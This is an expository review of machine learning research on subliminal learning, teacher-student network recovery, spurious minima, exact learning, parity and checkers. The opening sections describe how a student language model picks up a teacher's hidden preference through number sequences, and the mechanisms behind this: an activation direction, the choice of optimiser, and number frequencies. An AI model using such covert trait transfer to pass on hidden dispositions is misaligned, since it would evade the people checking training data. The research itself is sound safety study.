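Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single direction in the model's internal activations accounted for most of the effect. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations in roughly one direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations similarly. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They could not produce some traits, such as a preference for raccoons, by adding such a direction, and students did not acquire those traits.

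In experiments published in June 2026, Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended on the optimiser. Students trained with plain SGD reached a similar training loss to students trained with Adam but did not acquire the preference. In the LoRA adapters, a small share of the weights had very large gradients, which dominated SGD's updates but which Adam scaled down. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of an adapter also failed to transfer preferences in the three models they tested. They concluded that language models need an adaptive optimiser for subliminal learning.

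That conclusion was too general. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo transferred preferences in Pythia-160M with plain SGD, both through adapters and by fine-tuning every weight. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Blank and colleagues knew of another group's success with SGD but could not reproduce it. They used larger models trained to follow instructions, so the optimiser may matter more in such models. Even at similar training loss, the optimiser and learning rate can determine whether a hidden trait passes to the student.

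#### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must share a starting point. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a preference for some animal, with many combinations of settings. Controls learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose probability of naming the animal was higher than in any control, and the median increase among those students:

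| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

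In every row, far more students scored above every control than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared initial weights. But it was usually much weaker without them. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that did not exceed the controls. In OLMo models, sharing the pre-training text mattered more than sharing initial weights. The median increase was 3.4 points when only the text was shared and 2.1 points when only the initial weights were.

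Some of the signal lies in how often the teacher begins a sequence with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training sequences with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so most of the signal in OLMo must lie in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

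## Recovering a known target network

When a student fails to copy a ResNet, the cause could be the data, the student's capacity or the optimiser, and these are hard to tell apart. Researchers therefore study a much simpler version in which the teacher has one hidden layer with a few units, the student has at least as many units of the same kind, and examples are unlimited. The student can then represent the teacher exactly, so any error left after training comes from optimisation.

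In the most studied version, the student computes

f(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

with one weight vector wᵢ for each of its n units. The teacher has k units with weight vectors vⱼ, and the entries of x are independent standard normal numbers. The loss is half the average squared difference between the two outputs over all possible x. It has an exact formula, so no sampling is needed. The formula combines terms for pairs of units,

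E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

where θ is the angle between w and v. Most of the results below are for orthonormal teachers, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

### The function and the weights

At zero loss, the student agrees with the teacher on every input, but its weights can still differ from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A student with two units has to copy both, in either order. A student with three units could split the first and compute ReLU(0.3x₁) + ReLU(0.7x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that such copies and splits are the only zero-loss solutions when the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal. For these teachers, a student that recovers the function also recovers the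 weights, up to the order of the units and how it splits them.

If the student's output weights are trainable, it can also rescale its units. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a student can also replace a teacher unit with one that points the opposite way, provided the rest of the network supplies the linear term z. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) catalogued these symmetries for common activation functions and showed that a zero-loss student still contains the incoming weights of every teacher unit, up to sign or scale.

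A student with fewer units than the teacher can't match it exactly. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues found that when the student is much smaller, all but one of its units tend to copy one teacher unit each, and the last tends to average the remaining teacher units (*Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, 2023).

### A student with one reversed unit

A spurious minimum is a local minimum with a higher loss than the lowest the network could reach. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives an example with six teacher units and six student units. In coordinates where teacher unit j outputs ReLU(xⱼ), student units 2 to 6 are close to correct. Each has a weight of 0.99 on its own input, 0.31 on x₁, and −0.05 on each of the remaining four inputs. Student unit 1 has a weight of −0.60 on x₁, where it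 should have 1, and 0.22 on each of the other inputs.

Unit 1 points the wrong way, and the other five compensate by leaning towards x₁. The six weights on x₁ add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. Reversing unit 1 alone would upset this balance and raise the loss from 0.025 to about 0.31. Small changes to the weights in any direction also raise the loss, so gradient descent can't leave this minimum.

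A loss of 0.025 is an average squared error of 0.05, about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output. This student would predict well, but it is not a copy of the teacher. Dauphin and colleagues' argument that bad minima are rare applies only to minima far above the lowest loss, so it does not show that minima like this one are rare.

Gradient descent never lands exactly on a minimum, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that one was nearby. They ran training until the gradient was tiny, then used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the curvature and how fast the curvature changes nearby. These bounds guarantee that a true minimum with a loss above zero lies very close to where training stopped. They found such minima for every width from 6 to 20. The result extends to inputs with more dimensions, and to nearly all randomly drawn teachers when the dimension is high enough, because random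 vectors are then almost at right angles to each other.

They also counted how often gradient descent ended at a spurious minimum, in 1,000 runs for each pair of sizes:

| Teacher units | Student of equal width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

Larger teachers are therefore harder to recover when the student has the same number of units, and giving the student one extra unit helps less as the teacher grows. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima when the student had two or more extra units, but they only tested students with up to 20 units.

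### Families of minima

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, classify these minima by the number of student units that point against the teacher's units. The loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so they tracked these instead of the individual weights. They also assumed that all the reversed units are alike and that all the others are alike, which reduces the search for minima to 11 equations when the student and teacher have equal width. The solutions form separate families, each with its own loss, and simulated runs ended at the predicted values.

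The same compensation holds each family in place. More reversed units require more compensation from the rest, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable. For a teacher with 17 units, Huang and colleagues report where 10,000 runs ended (the table omits some other outcomes):

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
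| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminated the family of minima with a single reversed unit, but not the families with more. The extra unit contributes in the surviving minima, so they are new arrangements rather than old minima with an idle unit added. The benefit of a second extra unit is less certain than it appears from the table, because ordinary gradient descent with 19 units had a success rate of 77.50% in the same paper's comparison of optimisers.

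Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, used symmetry to prove similar results. In the six-unit example, swapping any two of inputs 2 to 6, along with their units, leaves the student unchanged. At equal width, minima with this kind of symmetry exist for six or more units. With one extra student unit they exist for eight or more teacher units, and with two extra units they disappear. The example that Safran and Shamir found with eight teacher units and nine student units is consistent with the zeros in the table, because two student units point against the same teacher unit, so it has two reversed units.

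### How an extra unit opens a way out

Replacing one unit of a student at a spurious minimum, with weights w, by two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1, leaves the output the same for every input and the gradient at zero. But the two new units can now move in opposite directions, by εu and −εu for some vector u.

These changes cancel for most inputs, but not near the boundary w·x = 0, where the original unit switches on, because one half can be active there while the other is not. Since ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is never less than ReLU(a + b), the move adds a small amount of output along the boundary. If the student's output was too low there, on a suitably weighted average, the extra output reduces the loss, so the minimum has become a saddle point.

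Safran and colleagues proved that splitting at least one unit provides such an escape when the teacher is orthonormal, the student starts no wider than the teacher, and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. In the six-unit example, the sum is 5.98. Every minimum they found in networks of 6 to 100 units met this condition, and splitting any of the units provided an escape. But the theorem covers only minima of the narrower student, and Huang and colleagues found that a wider student can have new ones.

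For the family with the most symmetry, Arjevani and Field calculated that adding one unit creates downward directions with a curvature of only about −0.0075 in large networks, so gradient descent would leave such a saddle slowly.

Extra student units also change the shape of the loss around a perfect copy of the teacher. When the student and teacher have the same width, the loss curves upwards in every direction from a perfect copy, so a run that gets close enough converges quickly. With extra units, the perfect copies form a continuous set, because the student can split a teacher unit among several of its own in any proportion. Safran and colleagues proved that the usual conditions for fast convergence then fail, even very close to a solution. A wider student may therefore get close to a perfect copy more often but take longer to match the teacher precisely.

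### Training wide and then shrinking

Martinelli and colleagues turned the advantage of width into a method for recovering a teacher's weights:

1. Train several students on the teacher's outputs, using a width at which they reach almost zero loss.
2. Collect the incoming weights of all their hidden units and group similar ones together. Copies of the teacher's units should recur across students, while surplus units should differ from one student to the next.
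3. Keep one unit from each large group, discard the rest, and fine-tune the resulting small network.

They tested it on 150 artificial teachers with 2 to 8 hidden units and 2 to 32 inputs. The teachers were deliberately difficult, with checkerboard-like outputs. The units used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, and training used a finite set of 30,000 examples.

For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 students with four hidden units reached zero loss. Starting with students of 8, 16 or 32 hidden units did recover the teacher, and the final network had four units and an error at the limit of machine precision. A four-unit network could therefore represent the solution, but training one directly did not find it. Students four times as wide as the teacher led to correct recovery for 118 of the 150 teachers. Extra width helped less when the teacher had many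 hidden units per input.

The method also worked on networks trained on real images. For a teacher with 256 hidden units trained on MNIST, the reconstruction had less than 1% extra units, and its weights closely matched the teacher's. For a ReLU network with 64 units trained on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction had almost twice as many units as the teacher. Pictures of clothing were enough to recover a network trained on digits, so the inputs need not come from the teacher's training set. The method needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its predicted labels.

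These results suggest that a wider student might also help in cases like the ResNet-20 experiment, where a student the same size as the teacher failed to reach a solution that existed. But Martinelli and colleagues recovered only small networks, because reaching a low enough loss in larger ones takes too much computation.

### Minima that survive any width

Making the student wider does not always remove the spurious minima. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) described a teacher with two inputs and three units of equal strength, whose weight vectors point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They proved that every student with three or more units has a spurious minimum for this teacher. AI helped them find the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

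Splitting a unit helps only if the student's output is too low along that unit's boundary. At the minimum constructed for three student units, the output along one unit's boundary is too high on average, so adding a ridge there would increase the error. Splitting that unit into any number of parts leaves the student at a minimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Safran and colleagues, which requires directions at right angles to one another, because three directions in a plane can't meet that condition.

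The proof shows that these minima exist, but not how often training reaches them. Huang and colleagues cite guarantees that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent succeeds in the limit of infinite width. A very wide student could therefore have spurious minima that training rarely finds.

### Adding a skip connection

Zimmermann and colleagues also found a change to the architecture that removes the spurious minima in this case. They added a skip connection, a trainable linear term b·x that goes straight from the input to the output. To see why it helps, write

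ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

Reversing a unit changes the sign of z but not |z|. Without a skip connection, the linear halves of all the units have to add up to the teacher's linear part, which can keep a unit reversed. With a skip connection, b can supply any missing linear part. In the six-unit example, reversing unit 1 and adjusting b to match would leave the loss unchanged, instead of raising it about twelvefold.

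The theorem applies if the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors all lie in one plane, and the student has at least as many units as the teacher. The student then computes exactly the same function as the teacher at every local minimum where the student's output weights are zero or positive. The input can have any number of dimensions, because only the teacher's weight vectors have to lie in a plane.

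The proof treats each unit as a line through the origin, since |w·x| is the same for w and −w. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines would all have to be distinct and alternate with the teacher's lines around the circle. If the student has more units than the teacher, it has too many lines to alternate this way. If they have the same number of units, the arrangement is possible, but Zimmermann and colleagues showed that it always has a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

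The skip connection makes the teacher's function easier to recover but leaves its weights less certain. A student can now represent ReLU(x₁) as ReLU(−x₁) + x₁, so its units' weight vectors can have the opposite sign from the teacher's even when it copies the function exactly.

The proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious equivalent in higher dimensions. It therefore doesn't cover the orthonormal teachers with six or more units that Safran and Shamir studied, although Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for these teachers too. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs and a single hidden layer without biases. With a finite dataset, Zimmermann and colleagues could rule out only spurious minima that have the lowest loss within a fixed distance, and only if the inputs approximate the normal distribution closely enough. The theorem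 also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges to an exact copy, and how skip connections affect the minima of deeper networks remains an open question.

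## Being right on every input

A student network that recovers its teacher's function is right on every input, however rare. People expect the same of a calculator or a chain of logical deductions. But most training aims for the weaker goal of low average error.

### The worst input and the average input

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that AI systems need exact learning if they are to reason reliably. The term comes from work by Dana Angluin in 1988. If ℓ(x) is the loss on input x, ordinary learning tries to lower the average of ℓ(x) over inputs from the training distribution. Exact learning tries to lower

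max over all allowed inputs x of ℓ(x).

Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A network that is wrong on one input in a million then has an average error of 0.000001, but its worst-case error is 1, the same as for a network that is always wrong. If the worst-case error is zero, the average error is zero for every possible distribution of inputs. Requiring a worst-case error of zero makes sense only where rules determine the right answer, as in arithmetic and logic but not in labelling photographs.

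### Small errors over many steps

Rare errors matter most in long tasks. If each step is right with probability q, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability qⁿ. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires about 99.999% accuracy per step.

Real errors aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models that had the plan and knowledge they needed and only had to carry out the steps. It found that accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in view. Letting the models think first reduced this effect, but making them larger did not. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. The simple formula can therefore be wrong in either direction.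 With one error per 1,000 steps on average, nearly all 1,000-step runs succeed if the errors cluster in a few runs, and none succeed if every run contains one step that the model always gets wrong.

Small errors can also change the situations a network faces later. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate an expert network controlling a simulated two-legged walker for 1,000 time steps. They made the problem as easy as they could, with plenty of data, no randomness in the expert's actions and an imitator large enough to represent the expert. The loss on single actions fell smoothly during training, but the reward for a whole run swung widely. In the 2023 version, they reported that the reward could vary by more than half its maximum between individual updates, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

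The swings continued even when every update used fresh data, so a lack of data was not the cause. Dropout, stronger weight decay and different architectures didn't stop them. Larger batches, a faster decay of the learning rate and averaging the weights over many updates reduced them, so Block and colleagues attribute the swings to noise in SGD. They illustrate the mechanism with a reward that collapses once the weights are more than a small distance from the best setting. At a constant learning rate, noise keeps the weights moving around that setting. This hardly affects a smooth loss, but it repeatedly takes the weights far enough away for the reward to collapse, while their average stays closer to the best setting. The noise that can steer SGD away from sharp minima can therefore also prevent a sufficiently accurate copy. The effect was much weaker for two of the other simulated bodies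 they tested.

### Statistical shortcuts

György and colleagues say that a learner has picked up a statistical shortcut when its rule works well on the training distribution but fails badly in the worst case. In their main example, each input has d bits, which represent two whole numbers L and R of d/2 bits each. One function outputs 1 when L ≥ R, and the other when L > R. Both are linear classifiers, because they can compare L and R using a weighted sum of the bits, with powers of two as weights. The functions differ only when L = R, which happens with probability 2^(−d/2) for random bits. For d = 64, that is about once in 4.3 billion inputs.

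A learner that chooses the wrong function will almost never make a mistake on random inputs, but it has not learned the target exactly. György and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of random examples any learner needs. If two possible targets disagree on a fraction p of inputs and the learner sees fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, the chance that any example distinguishes the targets is below ½. If none does, the learner can only guess, so for at least one target it fails with probability at least ¼. In the 64-bit example, reliable exact learning therefore takes at least 2.1 billion random examples.

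A learner could avoid this limit by always choosing ≥ over >, but ordinary networks have no such bias. Swapping the two numbers and swapping the labels turns the first function into the second. A fully connected network with the usual random starting weights treats the two inputs alike and the two labels alike, so before it sees a tie, it is as likely to learn one function as the other. György and colleagues say a similar result holds for transformers.

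The implicit bias of gradient descent doesn't solve this problem. With cross-entropy loss, a linear classifier approaches the largest margin, but in the paper's experiments the largest-margin classifier needed exponentially more examples as the numbers got longer. The paper also cites a 2023 result in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and training on examples of that problem destroyed the solution.

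### Frontier models on long deductions

In 2025, György and colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI systems "regularly and consistently falter" on easy deductive problems. Tests from 2026 support the narrower claim that the best models rarely fail on short deductions but fail more often as the deductions get longer.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell if a statement followed from a set of facts and simple if-then rules written in the programming language Prolog. All of them did well when the longest chain of rules was short, but most were close to the 50% expected from guessing once it exceeded 10 rules. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy still fell to 67% when the longest chain had 20 rules. A Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems in half a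 second.

As the chains got longer, many models increasingly answered that the statement did not follow. At a depth of 22, GPT-5.5 gave this answer correctly 84 times, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. The deeper problems were also much longer, up to about 62,000 tokens. Most models could write no more than 64,000 tokens in reply, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues think a larger limit might improve the results. When they kept the problem length fixed for four open models, greater depth still lowered accuracy.

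Other tests gave similar results. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the best models had error rates below 1% on one of the simplest tasks that require a long chain of reasoning, though errors still increased with the length of the chain. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on longer logic problems when the scoring ignored minor slips, but even the top models often failed to write a fully correct formal proof. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also found that accuracy fell with depth. After training on the task, a model with 4 billion weights matched the best of the much larger models at a depth of 28, but its accuracy was only 40%.

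György and colleagues acknowledged that newer models often fix the failures people report, but doubted that this removes the underlying cause. The 2026 tests can't settle that question because they show that models are not exact, but not whether the cause is statistical training, the limit on output length or something else.

### Why parity defeats gradient descent

Some functions are hard for gradient descent to learn even though a few examples are enough to identify them. The standard example is parity, where the output is 1 if a secret subset of the d input bits contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. Slightly more than d random examples usually determine the subset, and a computer can find it by solving linear equations.

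In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks wide enough to represent any parity. With inputs of around 30 bits, accuracy did not rise above chance in a reasonable time. Flipping any bit in the secret subset reverses the answer, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that gets one bit of the subset wrong is therefore no more accurate than a random guess, so training cannot approach the target gradually.

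They made this precise by asking how much the gradient depends on the target. At any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient over a random choice of target satisfies

variance ≤ G²/|H|,

where |H| is the number of possible targets, any two of which must be uncorrelated, and G² is a bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For squared loss, the reason is short:

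1. The gradient of the loss depends on the target h only through the average of h(x)∇f(x) over inputs, where f is the network. Each entry of this average is the correlation between h and one entry of ∇f.
2. Uncorrelated functions are like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of ∇f with all the targets add up to at most G².
3. If there are |H| targets, the average squared correlation is at most G²/|H|.

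Gradient descent fails to learn a parity of many bits because the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target. There are 2ᵈ parities of d bits, so for d = 30 the variance of the gradient across targets is at most about a billionth of G². The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore typically has a length of at most G/33,000. The bound holds for any architecture and doesn't involve spurious minima.

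A network can still memorise examples of a parity. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained one on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid with random black squares, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. It fitted the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones, much like a network trained on random labels.

The usual preference for simple, slowly varying functions makes it even harder to be right on every input. Suppose the target is the parity of all the bits and the training set contains every input except one. Every input one bit away from the missing one has the opposite label, so a learner that relies on the nearest examples will mislabel the missing input. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* cites work showing that the loss landscape for transformers on parity is very steep, so a preference for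 flat minima is unlikely to help. Photographs are different because their labels correlate with simple features. Abbe and Sandon point out that the object in a picture is related to whether the picture was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly related to that pixel, which gives training a starting point.

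The variance bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't prove that SGD must fail. The gradient on a single example also contains information about that example's label. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on random examples. Abbe and Sandon show that SGD can learn parities if it starts from carefully designed weights, but that gradient descent with even a tiny amount of added noise cannot learn them in a practical number of steps.

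### Modular arithmetic

Multiplication modulo a prime has a similar problem. The target multiplies its input by a secret number a and returns the remainder after division by a prime p. With a = 3 and p = 7, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give 3, 6 and 2. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) that such functions are nearly uncorrelated for different values of a, and that the variance of the gradient is at most about 1/√p, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the network. This bound shrinks more slowly than the one for parity, but it is still tiny for the large primes used in cryptography.

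Takhanov and colleagues found the same limit for waves of very high frequency. They trained a small network to learn the fractional part of ax. When a came from a large enough range, the mean squared error never fell below 1/12, the error from always answering ½. Small networks can learn modular arithmetic for primes such as 97, often by grokking, but Takhanov and colleagues say this late success doesn't happen for larger primes.

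### Chosen examples and intermediate steps

The lower bound for the two comparison functions assumes random examples. A teacher who chooses the examples can include a tie. György and colleagues proved that for any linear classifier on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes the largest-margin classifier exactly right. For 64 bits, that is 130 examples instead of billions. But the teacher has to know the target to choose the set, and the set suits only that kind of learner. György and colleagues expect a neural network to do poorly with so few examples. Even for the linear classifier, gradient descent was very slow to reach the exact solution.

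Intermediate steps help more with parity. A network can compute the parity of eight bits by combining them in four pairs, then combining the four results in two pairs, and then combining the last two results. If the training data include the intermediate results, the network has to learn only which two values to combine at each step. With 30 bits there are 435 possible pairs, compared with about a billion parities, so the variance bound allows a signal more than two million times larger.

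*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update if it receives the correct intermediate results during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training in stages can teach a transformer to compute these intermediate results without writing them out.

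Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to determine whether the number of downward slopes in several pictures of lines was odd or even. When there were many pictures, training on the final answer alone made no progress, even after 20,000 updates. Adding the slope of each line to the training targets gave much better results after 2,500 updates.

Learning the steps doesn't guarantee that a model will be right on every input. When György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic problems with written-out reasoning, it reached 1.0 accuracy on new problems of the same kind but 0.999 on problems generated differently.

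### Networks that provably learn arithmetic

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient descent can, with high probability, learn binary addition and multiplication exactly. Each training example shows one small rule, such as how to add two bits or pass on a carry. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are about a million pairs of such numbers. The trained network runs repeatedly on its own output, and rounding the output to zeros and ones after every pass stops small errors from building up.

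The proof uses a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the average prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. Rules that match the current input have positive weights, and the others have zero or small negative weights. For addition, an output bit can become wrong only if at least four rules interfere, and at most one can. Single networks vary randomly around the average prediction, so the method averages the outputs of many networks. The number of networks it needs grows roughly as the square of the number of bits.

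Gradient descent can therefore learn an algorithm exactly, but here the training data already contain every step of the algorithm, encoded so that the rules barely interfere with one another. The network must also be retrained for longer numbers. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to algorithms such as breadth-first search.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, removed the limit on length. They trained small networks as controllers that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, so the grid supplies as much memory as a calculation needs. The training data include an expert's actions but not its internal states. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, some controllers correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits. The longest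 of these calculations took about 50 million steps. If errors were independent, an average of one error per 50 million steps would cause at least one error in about 63% of such runs.

The training data did not force this result. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller that matches the expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Five of the six network configurations large enough to represent this controller still passed the long tests for addition. The implicit bias of training seems to favour the exact rule here, though Papazov and colleagues don't know why.

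Passing long tests doesn't prove exactness either. The researchers showed that no general method can take any two controllers and calculate a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. The researchers then extracted a simple table of states and actions from the trained networks and proved that it always acts as the expert does. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. The guarantee covers the table, but extending it to the network itself depends on the network's internal states staying close to those in the table, which the researchers tested but didn't prove.

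### Leaving exactness to a checker

A system can also be reliable if a conventional program checks a fallible network's answers. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, trained a transformer with 800,000 weights to solve Sudoku by repeatedly ruling out digits, guessing when it got stuck and starting again when it detected a contradiction. It solved 99.999% of the hard test puzzles. It gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts, and in the rest it was either right or gave no answer. A short program that checks finished grids against the rules could have rejected all four wrong answers.

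Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. György and colleagues describe systems such as AlphaProof, in which a network guides the search for a proof and a checker accepts only valid ones. A poor network slows the search but doesn't lead to false proofs. However, if a problem is in ordinary language, a network usually has to translate it into formal language first, and the checker can't verify that the translation means the same as the original. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that didn't.
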